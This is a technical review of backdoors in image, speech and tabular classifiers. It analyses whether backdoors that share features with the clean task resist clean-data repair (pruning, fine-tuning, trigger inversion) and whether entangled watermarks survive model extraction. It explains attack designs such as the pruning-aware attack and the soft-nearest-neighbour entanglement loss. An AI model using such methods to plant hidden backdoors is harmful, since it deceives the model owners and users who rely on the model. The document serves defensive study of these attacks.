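# Backdoors entangled with clean-task features: whether shared features prevent removal or aid detection

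## Backdoors, clean-data repair and the meaning of entanglement

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or a burst of noise in a recording. The model behaves as expected on all other inputs, so testing it on ordinary data will not reveal the backdoor. An owner who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing what the trigger looks like, using clean-data repair, which means retraining or trimming the model with a small set of trusted examples. Some of the best-known repair methods rely on the backdoor being separate from the normal task, in parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use.

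With entanglement, by contrast, the network uses much the same internal resources for triggered inputs as for clean ones. In principle, this should make a backdoor hard to remove without also harming performance on the normal task. Attackers have tried to create entanglement for that reason, and so have model owners who plant a backdoor as a watermark to prove later that a copy of the model is theirs.

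Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what became the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a detector to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Some of the training images showed stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, but were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

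The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the target label, and the 89.3% is the clean accuracy. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing clean accuracy. The poisoning rate, which matters later, is the fraction of training examples that are altered. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defence, uses essentially these measures.

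### Who controls the training

Gu and his co-authors assumed a powerful attacker: an outside trainer who can alter the data, change the learning procedure or set weights by hand. The customer sends the trainer a dataset and a network design, gets the trained weights back, and checks only that accuracy on held-out examples is high enough.

A weaker attacker can only slip altered examples into data that the victim collects and uses to train the model. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call these attacks poison-only. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) regard them as the more practical threat because they require less of the attacker.

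An attacker who controls training can write the overlap between triggered and clean inputs into the training objective by adding a term that penalises differences between their internal representations. The soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly groups of points intermingle, can serve as such a term. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes another example, the Wasserstein backdoor, in which the attacker trains a second model to generate triggers that reduce the distance between natural and triggered data in the victim's internal space. A poison-only attacker cannot change the objective and can influence the overlap only through the choice of examples.

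### Repairing a model with clean data

A classifier can be split into two parts. The feature extractor φ turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies those numbers by weights w and picks the class with the highest score. The defender has the trained model and a small clean dataset, often about 5% the size of the original training set.

Fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The defender continues training the whole network, φ and w together, on correctly labelled clean examples, and hopes that the backdoor fades. This does not assume that the backdoor is separate from the clean task, and a separate backdoor is in fact the hard case. As Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain in *Fine-Pruning*, gradient descent, the usual training rule, adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input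 has no effect on the clean error, so fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged.

Results from fine-tuning on clean data vary widely. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with BadNets-style backdoors for a single pass over clean images, and attack success stayed between 93% and 96%. The same treatment reduced it to 11% and 0% in two face recognisers with a different kind of backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used fine-tuning to cut the attack success of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 17%. They first randomly cropped, flipped and partly blanked the clean images, and they suspect that this sometimes produced patches resembling the trigger, which the model then learned to ignore. A report that fine-tuning "failed" or "worked" is therefore hard to interpret without details of how it was done.

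Linear probing freezes φ and retrains only w. It does depend on separation, at least in the representation, because the last layer receives only φ(x) and can treat triggered inputs differently only if φ maps them somewhere different. Consistent with this, Min and colleagues found that linear probing repaired their image classifiers when triggered inputs formed their own cluster, but failed when triggered inputs were entangled with clean members of the target class. They judged the entanglement from two-dimensional plots of the representations for one of their attacks, so this evidence is suggestive but imprecise.

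Pruning is the defence that most explicitly assumes the backdoor and the normal task use separate neurons. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and deletes neurons from the least active upward until clean accuracy drops past a limit. The first deletions change nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs use those neurons. The next deletions remove neurons that only triggered inputs activate, which weakens the backdoor. Further deletions begin to harm the normal task. With a limit of 4% on the loss of clean accuracy, attack success fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign detector. If the backdoor used neurons that fire strongly for clean inputs, pruning would reach them last. Liu and colleagues therefore recommended fine-pruning, which prunes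 first and then fine-tunes, so that fine-tuning can act on any backdoor neurons that pruning missed.

Distillation means training one network to imitate another. Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on clean data and use it as the teacher for the original backdoored model, the student. They collapse the activations at several depths into maps of where in the image the network responds most strongly. They then train the student on clean examples with an added penalty for the distance between its maps and the teacher's. Averaged over six attacks, attack success was 99% before repair, 37% after plain fine-tuning and 7% after distillation, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The method does not require the backdoor to occupy its own neurons, but the teacher must presumably have already lost part of its response to the trigger, since the student would learn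 little from a teacher with the backdoor fully intact.

### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion the defender looks for the trigger itself, by searching for an input change that sends many inputs to one class. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method of Wang and colleagues, is the usual reference point. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

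over a set of clean images x. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class $y_t$. The second, with weight λ, keeps the mask small. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns almost any image into that class.

In a normal model, the mask for every class is fairly large, because an image must change a lot to pass for another class. Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor as an extra "trigger dimension" along which any input can reach the target class with a change no larger than the trigger. They score each class by how far its mask size is from the median, relative to the typical deviation, and flag abnormally small masks that score above 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below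 2.

A recovered trigger also makes repair much easier. In a procedure called unlearning, the defender stamps the trigger onto some clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on them. One pass reduced attack success to 6.7% or lower on all six models, including the four on which training with clean images alone had barely reduced it.

The search depends on assumptions about the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists two: the trigger works on inputs from any class and, for Neural Cleanse in particular, it covers a small local area. Wang and colleagues themselves found that in 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out. *BEAGLE* (2023) notes more generally that an inversion method suited to one attack may fail on another.

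A further assumption, which bears directly on entanglement, is that the shortcut looks different from the features that normally lead the model to predict the class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a case where this failed. Neural Cleanse, applied to an unpoisoned class, recovered a highly effective "trigger" that resembled an actual airplane, and the model predicted "airplane". It was a trigger only in the sense that anything airplane-like would be. A backdoor that worked through the natural features of its target class could be hard to distinguish from this.

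### Three senses of entanglement

Entanglement most often means overlapping representations, where φ maps triggered inputs into the region already occupied by clean members of the target class. The opposite is latent separability, in which the two groups form distinct clusters. Qi and colleagues found latent separability across a wide range of earlier poisoning attacks and offered two explanations. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the network learns an exceptionally strong signal for it. Second, the trigger has little to do with what the image shows, so the network learns a shortcut for it, in effect a second and mostly unrelated task. One family of defences clusters the representations of the training data and discards the suspicious cluster, which works only if the clusters are separate.

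In a second sense, entanglement means that the neurons which carry the backdoor also serve the clean task. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detectors, by contrast, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. But mixing can also happen without anyone planning it. Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to prune in a face recogniser with 1,283 identities. In a layer with only 160 neurons, pruning until attack success fell to 1.6% also cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%, which they attributed to heavy mixing of clean and backdoor neurons. When they pruned the last convolutional layer instead, attack success fell below 1% and accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. So the backdoor and the clean task can share many neurons in one layer, while pruning another layer can disable the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

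Entanglement can also refer to gradients. The gradient for an example records how the error on that example responds to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the gradients for clean and triggered examples point the same way, a training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the step weakens it, and if they are at right angles, a small step leaves it roughly unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that treats right-angled gradients as characteristic of backdoors, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that existing defences are especially weak when the gradients are far from right angles.

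One of these conditions can easily hold without another. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a common type of neuron outputs any number from zero upward, so a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than on which neuron fires. Suppose two neurons output (1, 3) for clean inputs and (3, 1) for triggered ones. Both kinds of input use both neurons, but their representations are easy to tell apart. Representations can also match when some neurons are not shared. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in a digit recogniser, and a network with such filters could still give a triggered image the same final representation as a clean one. Gradients depend on labels as well as activations, so two inputs with the same representation but opposite labels produce last-layer gradients in opposite directions. If two inputs reach the same final representation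 through different early neurons, their gradients may agree in the last layer and differ in every layer below it.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose φ outputs two numbers and the last layer has weights (1, 2). The score is the first number plus twice the second, and a positive score means the target class. φ maps clean inputs labelled positive to (1, 0) and clean inputs labelled negative to (−1, 0). These score 1 and −1, so the classifier gets both right.

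With a separate backdoor, the trigger moves the negative input from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1). This raises its score from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, so the classifier labels it positive. Setting the second weight to zero returns the score to −1 and leaves both clean scores unchanged. Pruning would find this repair immediately because the second feature is inactive on clean data.

Fine-tuning on clean data would leave the second weight at 2, because a linear classifier's gradient from an example is proportional to the example's features, and every clean input has a zero in second place. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would reduce the second weight, but that effect doesn't depend on the clean data.) Clean training can enlarge the first weight, and once that exceeds 2, the triggered input scores below zero. The second weight is still there, however, so a stronger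 trigger that reached (−1, 2) would work until the first weight passed 4. If the trigger instead set the first feature to zero, moving the input to (0, 1), the clean and backdoor gradients would be at right angles and the triggered score would stay at 2 however long training continued.

In the entangled backdoor, the trigger moves (−1, 0) to (1, 0), exactly where the clean positive input lies. Zeroing the second weight does not change the triggered input's score. Any rule on these two features, however complicated, assigns both inputs the same label, so rejecting the triggered input means misclassifying the clean positive. Fine-tuning the last layer on clean data makes matters slightly worse, because each increase in the first weight also raises the triggered input's score.

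But the original images still differ, because one of them has a trigger on it. A different φ could send the triggered image back to (−1, 0), and the classifier would then get everything right. So this kind of entanglement protects the backdoor against changes to the last layer, but not necessarily against changes to earlier layers. Min and colleagues found something similar in real networks. Where linear probing had failed, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and retrained the extractor, and attack success fell sharply with a modest loss of clean accuracy. This repair is difficult in practice because clean data contain no triggered images. The training error therefore doesn't specify where φ should put them, and fine-tuning can move them to the right place only as a side effect.

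Real overlap is usually partial. If the trigger moved the input to (1, 0.1), weights of (1, −20) would give it a score of −1 without affecting the two clean points. But clean inputs in a real network are scattered, and these weights would misclassify a genuine positive at (1, 0.1). How much clean accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor depends on how many clean inputs lie where the triggered ones land.

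The example also applies to detection. With weights (1, 0), the negative input has to move a distance of 1 before the classifier changes its answer. With weights (1, 2), it has to move only about 0.45 in the right direction, and that shorter distance is the kind of irregularity that reveals a separate backdoor. The entangled backdoor works with weights (1, 0), so the last layer can look normal. Neural Cleanse, however, searches over pixels. A small sticker that moves an image's representation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) is still a suspiciously small pixel change, so overlap in the representation does not by itself defeat trigger inversion.

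### Judging a case

Any backdoor can be removed if the defender will accept any loss of accuracy and any amount of work. Liu and colleagues noted that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch. A claim that a backdoor "resists removal" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which repairs it covers and how much loss of clean accuracy is allowed. The published tests are also narrow. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defence papers evaluate on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and that hardly any test against an attacker who knows the defence.

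Detection needs the same care, because it depends on where the defender looks. Abad and colleagues sort defences by whether they examine inputs, representations, or the model's parameters (parameter-space defences), and a backdoor that is undetectable in one of these places may be easy to detect in another. For each attempt at entanglement, we therefore need to know whether repair with clean data failed at a clean accuracy that the owner would accept, and whether the backdoor became easier or harder to find.

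## The pruning-aware attack on neurons the clean task uses

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues proposed pruning as a defence and then designed an attack to defeat it. Their pruning-aware attack makes triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons, which earlier attacks had not tried to do. They responded to this attack by arguing that clean data can retrain any neuron that clean inputs activate. The paper's results support the attack well, but its argument for retraining is weaker.

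They reproduced three backdoors from earlier research. In a face recogniser covering 1,283 people, a particular pair of sunglasses made the model identify the wearer as one chosen person. In a spoken-digit recogniser, a noise pattern raised the answer by one, so that "three" became "four". In a traffic-sign detector, the trigger was a Post-it note, and the marked training images carried random wrong labels instead of a single target class. Attack success for this third backdoor is the fraction of the detector's accuracy that the note destroys. The attacker's task is easier here because any wrong answer counts.

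### Why pruning worked on early backdoors

In the last convolutional layer of the face recogniser, some neurons were almost inactive for ordinary faces and clearly active for faces with the sunglasses. Gu and colleagues had already seen such neurons in their traffic-sign detectors. The usual explanation is that the network has more neurons than the task needs, and training puts the backdoor into the unused ones.

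Liu and colleagues pruned only this last convolutional layer, where they expected deletions to have the largest effect. Attack success dropped sharply once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of its neurons, while clean accuracy had barely changed. A real defender can't see this drop without triggered inputs, so she has to keep deleting until clean accuracy suffers. With the 4% limit on lost accuracy, pruning also cut the speech backdoor's success rate from 77% to 13%.

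### Moving the backdoor onto shared neurons

The pruning-aware attacker controls training and prunes the network before the defender can. She trains it on clean data, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The backdoor then has to use neurons that the clean task also needs. If the smaller network can't learn both the clean task and the backdoor, she puts neurons back until it can. Finally, she restores the remaining deleted neurons, because the customer expects a network of the agreed size, and adjusts them to stay inactive on clean inputs.

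In the resulting face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were inactive for both clean and triggered faces, and both activated the same remaining neurons. The shared neurons made up a smaller share of the layer in the other two networks, at 3% for traffic signs and 15% for speech.

Making the attack pruning-aware barely lowered attack success or clean accuracy on faces and speech. On traffic signs, attack success before any defence fell from 99% to 90%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.0%. Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged in all three tasks, but a customer who checks accuracy against a contract might notice a loss of almost three points.

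Pruning no longer helped against the pruning-aware attack. In face recognition, the backdoor failed only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In traffic sign recognition, pruning lowered clean accuracy while attack success stayed high.

Liu and colleagues call the restored neurons "decoys", because the defender deletes them first without affecting the backdoor. The backdoor survives because the next deletions damage the clean task as well, not because of the decoys. The defender stops when accuracy falls, not after a fixed number of deletions, so if the backdoor had its own quiet neurons, she would reach them however many decoys she had to delete first.

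### Why clean data can reach a shared neuron

Consider a single neuron that receives the previous layer's outputs h and computes a = max(0, w·h + b). It then adds v·a to a score s. For a clean example with error ℓ, the gradients for its outgoing and incoming weights are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,v\,h & \text{if } a > 0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } a = 0. \end{cases}$$

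If no clean example activates a neuron, its weights get zero gradient when the network is fine-tuned on clean data. If clean examples do activate it, the gradients are generally nonzero and fine-tuning can change the weights. Fine-tuning should therefore leave a backdoor on idle neurons in place, though pruning should remove it. A backdoor on neurons that the clean task also uses should survive pruning, but fine-tuning should remove it. Fine-pruning combines the two methods, so on this argument it should remove the backdoor in either case.

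The table gives the results that Liu and colleagues report. Each cell shows attack success in per cent, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.8) |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8 (97.4) | 0.0 (97.8) | 0.0 (97.7) |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0 (99.0) | 43.5 (99.0) | 2.0 (98.8) |
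| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0 (98.8) | 52.0 (98.8) | 0.0 (98.6) |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 (84.9) | 92.1 (85.7) | 28.8 (87.3) |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9 (82.0) | 41.9 (87.2) | 36.6 (87.4) |

Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the six networks and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. In this experiment, then, removing the backdoor did not require a large loss of clean accuracy, even though it shared neurons with the clean task.

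### How well the results fit the argument

Sharing neurons with the clean task protects a backdoor from pruning in all three tasks, but the tests cover only pruning by average activity in a single layer.

If the claim about fine-tuning is right, fine-tuning alone should barely affect the ordinary backdoor and do much more damage to the pruning-aware one. The results in the table match this on one task out of three. On traffic signs, fine-tuning left the ordinary backdoor with 92.1% attack success and the pruning-aware one with 41.9%. On faces, it removed both backdoors completely, although the ordinary one should have survived. On speech, the pruning-aware backdoor kept a higher success rate (52.0%) than the ordinary one (43.5%), the reverse of what the claim implies. The paper gives a single figure for each case, with no spread across training runs, so the reversal on speech could be chance.

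The face result doesn't contradict the mathematics, which covers only the neuron's own weights. Whether the neuron fires for a triggered input also depends on h, and clean data can change the earlier layers that produce h. A neuron with a low average activation may also fire on a few clean images. Either effect would let fine-tuning disturb a backdoor on mostly idle neurons. Liu and colleagues did not measure which weights changed, so we can't tell whether either effect explains the face result.

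In the speech experiments, fine-tuning alone left 52.0% attack success and fine-pruning left none. This gap is hard to explain if, as Liu and colleagues say, the pruning step removes only decoys from a pruning-aware network and fine-tuning then eliminates the backdoor. The decoys are inactive on clean inputs, so deleting them first should make little difference to fine-tuning. Perhaps the pruning went past the decoys and also damaged some shared neurons, which fine-tuning then rebuilt from clean data alone.

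The same figures weaken the paper's advice that an attacker who expects plain fine-tuning should go back to the ordinary backdoor. The paper scores the defender by clean accuracy minus attack success. On speech, fine-tuning scores 0.555 against the ordinary backdoor but only 0.468 against the pruning-aware one. The attacker should therefore prefer the pruning-aware backdoor, which shares neurons with the clean task, even against fine-tuning on speech. Fine-pruning scores 0.968 and 0.986 against the two backdoors respectively, so the recommendation to use it still stands for speech.

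*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) gave stronger evidence against the second claim. Veldanda and Garg, the latter also a co-author of *Fine-Pruning*, retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings. They found versions in which clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons, even without any pruning beforehand. In their comparison, fine-pruning reduced the sunglasses backdoor's attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%. They attribute this to the shared neurons. That explains why pruning failed, but fine-pruning also includes fine-tuning, which by the 2018 argument should have worked on exactly these neurons.

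Fine-tuning on clean data can change a shared neuron's weights because clean inputs activate the neuron, but those changes may not remove the backdoor. Both gradients in the formula contain the factor ∂ℓ/∂s, which is close to zero when the network already classifies the clean examples confidently and correctly, so the weights may barely move. When they do move, the change could even strengthen the backdoor.

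Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and they acknowledged that she might choose weights close to a solution that is good on clean data and still contains the backdoor, which they could not rule out. They also did not test an attacker who prepares for both steps of fine-pruning, since they designed their attack to defeat only the pruning step.

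### Fine-pruning in later comparisons

Abad and colleagues rank fine-pruning as the third most common baseline in the defence literature. It has performed poorly in recent tests, and its results have been surprisingly inconsistent.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested this pruning method against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and seven kept more than 60% attack success. It was the weakest of the four pruning methods they tried. The other three choose neurons by signs of a backdoor, such as how strongly a neuron reacts to changes in its weights, rather than by low activity alone.

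Their results also undercut the idea that pruning first makes fine-tuning more effective. Plain fine-tuning left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning in nine of the twelve cases, even though fine-pruning had five times as much clean data. The gap was largest for DFST, an attack in which the attacker controls training. Its success rate was 2% after plain fine-tuning and 94% after fine-pruning. However, plain fine-tuning usually lost one or two percentage points more clean accuracy, so it may have lowered attack success more simply because it was more aggressive.

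Published results for fine-pruning differ widely even for a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, one of the simplest cases. Xu, Liu and colleagues report 72% attack success after fine-pruning. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, report 100%, although in their tests fine-pruning reduced attack success to under 1% for a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, report 5% or lower for BadNets in all eleven of their training runs.

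Training settings probably explain much of this. Xu and colleagues retrained BadNets models without the usual reduction in learning rate towards the end of training. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation had previously removed the backdoor in all 33 attempts, but now succeeded in only 15. Against four other attacks trained in the usual way, the same three methods succeeded in one attempt out of 69. As Veldanda and Garg found in 2020, whether fine-pruning works may depend more on how the network was trained than on the type of backdoor.

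Results from other kinds of model are no better. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor in transformers for tabular data that fine-pruning removed from one architecture on small two-class tasks but not on larger or multi-class ones. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attack success in object detectors fell only when the detector itself was collapsing. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes an image backdoor that stayed near full strength until pruning had removed almost all of a layer's 512 filters, by which point clean accuracy had collapsed too. The pruning-aware attack produced the same pattern in 2018.

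Xu and colleagues also measured how fine-pruning affects accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. They applied it to networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a backdoor, and clean accuracy still fell by about 1.05 points. The loss shrank with more clean data, from 3.79 points with 1% of the training set to 0.28 with all of it. Networks trained without the late reduction in learning rate instead gained accuracy, by 1.68 points in one set of runs. A similar effect may explain why the 2018 traffic-sign detectors became more accurate after repair. Lost accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor was entangled with the clean task, unless the same repair reduces a clean model's accuracy by less.

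## Entangled watermarks that make removal cost accuracy

Model owners who use a backdoor as a watermark have also tried entanglement. Anyone who can send inputs to a classifier can copy it by collecting its answers to many inputs and training a new model on them (model extraction). *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes how an owner checks a suspect model by sending it the watermarked inputs. If the model gives the planted answers often enough, it is probably a copy.

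Here the model's owner plants the backdoor and a thief tries to remove it, so the owner wants watermark success, the counterpart of attack success, to stay high. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) observed that ordinary watermarks rarely survive extraction. They designed Entangled Watermark Embedding so that removing the watermark would also reduce the stolen model's accuracy.

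### A shared neuron that did not save the watermark

Jia and colleagues start with a network small enough to write out. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The watermark is that it must also answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that ordinary inputs never take. Write R(x) for max(0, x), and σ for a function that rises above 0.5, giving the answer 1, when its argument is positive. The watermarked network is

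$$\hat y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big).$$

For ordinary inputs, the argument simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. At x₂ = −1, the second term vanishes and the third contributes −1, so the argument becomes x₁, which is positive, and the watermark works. The third neuron outputs between 2 and 3 for ordinary inputs and 1 for watermarked ones, so it is active for both.

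A thief who queries this network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy of the same design gets

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(0.96R(x_1) + 0.54R(x_2) + 0.54R(x_2) - 1\big).$$

This is almost the same rule on ordinary inputs. But at x₂ = −1 the argument is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the watermark is lost. Ordinary inputs determine only the combined contribution of the second and third neurons for x₂ between 0 and 1. Many pairs of neurons make that contribution, and the thief's data contains nothing to single out the pair that also gives the right answer at x₂ = −1.

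The pruning-aware attack relied on shared neurons to survive pruning, but the toy network shows that sharing a neuron does not protect a watermark from a thief who trains a new network on the old one's outputs. Jia and colleagues concluded that watermarked and ordinary inputs must also produce similar activations. Ordinary training does not produce this similarity. In a network with 32 hidden neurons that they trained on MNIST handwritten digits, images with a plain watermark activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

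### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To make the activations similar, the owner needs a measure of how thoroughly two groups of points intermingle. Jia and colleagues took theirs from Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, who had extended a loss from 2007. For N points x₁, …, x_N with group labels y₁, …, y_N, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq i,\ y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

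For each point, the fraction is the probability that another point, chosen at random with nearer points more likely to be chosen, belongs to the same group. If the groups form separate clusters, this probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two equally large groups are thoroughly mixed, the probability is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours near points. Suppose a point has one neighbour from its own group at distance 1 and one from the other group at distance 3. At T = 1, the probability of choosing the neighbour from its own group is 0.9997, and the loss is 0.0003. At T = 100, the probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.65, although no point has moved. A high enough temperature can therefore make any two groups look mixed. Frosst and colleagues avoid this by using gradient descent to find the lowest loss over all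 temperatures. Jia and colleagues likewise adjust the temperature during training, with a separate one for each layer. They found that its starting value made little difference to whether the owner could later prove theft.

The owner picks a source class and a target class, adds a trigger to inputs from the source class, and trains the model to give them the target label. The full training loss is

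$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y) - \kappa\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)},X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\,Y',\,T^{(l)}\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification error. In the second, the two X's are layer l's representations of the watermarked inputs and of ordinary inputs from the target class, and Y′ records which group each belongs to. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the two groups' representations together in every layer in the sum. The weight κ sets the strength of this effect and is zero for batches of ordinary data. When Jia and colleagues raised κ, watermark success approached 100% and accuracy fell.

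A "1" with a small square in the corner still looks like a "1", so it is hard for the network to place it among the "9"s while keeping out ordinary "1"s, the source class. Mixing the marked "1"s with the "9"s does not in itself make classification harder, since both carry the target label. Frosst and colleagues found that mixing all the classes in a classifier's hidden layers slightly improved its accuracy.

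### What survived extraction

Jia and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that trains on watermarks using the classification error alone. The thief in their tests knows the network's design and has all the original training inputs, but not their labels. The thief has the owner's model label those inputs, then uses them to train a copy from scratch. In the table, watermark success is the percentage of watermarked inputs that get the target label, minus the same percentage for a model with no watermark. The last column gives the accuracy of the owner's model with a plain watermark and with an entangled one.

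| Task | Plain watermark: owner's model → copy | Entangled watermark: owner's model → copy | Owner's accuracy: plain / entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98 → 0.31 | 99.90 → 65.68 | 99.03 / 98.91 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.76 → 8.96 | 87.83 → 58.10 | 90.48 / 90.31 |
| Speech Commands | 98.67 → 3.55 | 96.49 → 41.65 | 98.11 / 97.50 |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet | 75.60 → 5.68 | 94.24 → 24.63 | 91.64 / 88.33 |
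| CIFAR-10 | 19.90 → 7.83 | 25.74 → 18.74 | 85.82 / 85.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37 → 8.31 | 67.87 → 21.55 | 54.11 / 53.85 |

On average, 38.39% of entangled watermarks survived in the copy, against 5.77% of plain ones, and the owner's model lost 0.81 points of accuracy. Most of that average loss comes from the Fashion MNIST ResNet, which lost 3.31 points. The other five models lost about 0.3 points each.

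The watermark may lower accuracy by more than 0.81 points, because that figure comes from a comparison with models that carry a plain watermark. On CIFAR-100, Jia and colleagues found that both kinds of watermark lowered accuracy compared with an unmarked model, and that the loss grew as they added classes. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* They found that some models unlearned a whole class during embedding, and they name this scheme as an example. If the ResNet's entire loss fell on one of its ten equally large classes, accuracy on that class would have dropped by about 33 points.

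The ResNet and CIFAR results are much weaker than the first three. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so visible differences between a watermarked image and a target-class image pass through to later layers. Jia and colleagues could not entangle such watermarks in ResNets, so they used watermark images from a different dataset instead. On CIFAR-10, even the owner's model learned the watermark poorly, at 25.74%, and the copy scored 18.74%, with a spread of 12.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the baseline's watermark was almost absent before extraction, so extraction could hardly weaken it.

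These results show that entangled watermarks survive extraction better, but not that removing them reduces accuracy. Averaged over the six tasks, extraction cut the entangled watermark's success rate from 79% to 38%, and the copies were 1.9 points less accurate than the originals. Copies of the plainly watermarked models lost 2.2 points, so weakening the entangled watermark came with no extra loss of accuracy.

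A half-removed watermark can still support a claim of ownership, because the owner only has to show that the suspect model's answers are unlikely to be chance. Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries suffice for 95% confidence if the watermark's success rate is above 23%, and just under 100 if it is 18.74%. An attacker with a malicious backdoor would usually want a far higher rate, and an owner may need a higher one too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) embedded the same watermark in models for five datasets and judged even the initial success rates, such as 15.5% on CIFAR-10, too low to support a claim of ownership.

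### Pruning and the source of the labels

Jia and colleagues next let the thief use the standard backdoor defences. After extraction, the thief pruned the copy's least active neurons. On both datasets they tried, watermark success fell below 20% only when accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. This is the paper's clearest case of removal reducing accuracy, and it resembles what happened when Liu and colleagues pruned their pruning-aware networks.

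Watermarks that are not entangled can also survive pruning, though. When Lee and colleagues pruned 55 models with eleven kinds of watermark, only seven fell below 80% success. They removed the smallest weights in the fully connected layers, whereas Jia and colleagues removed inactive neurons, so the two tests are not equivalent.

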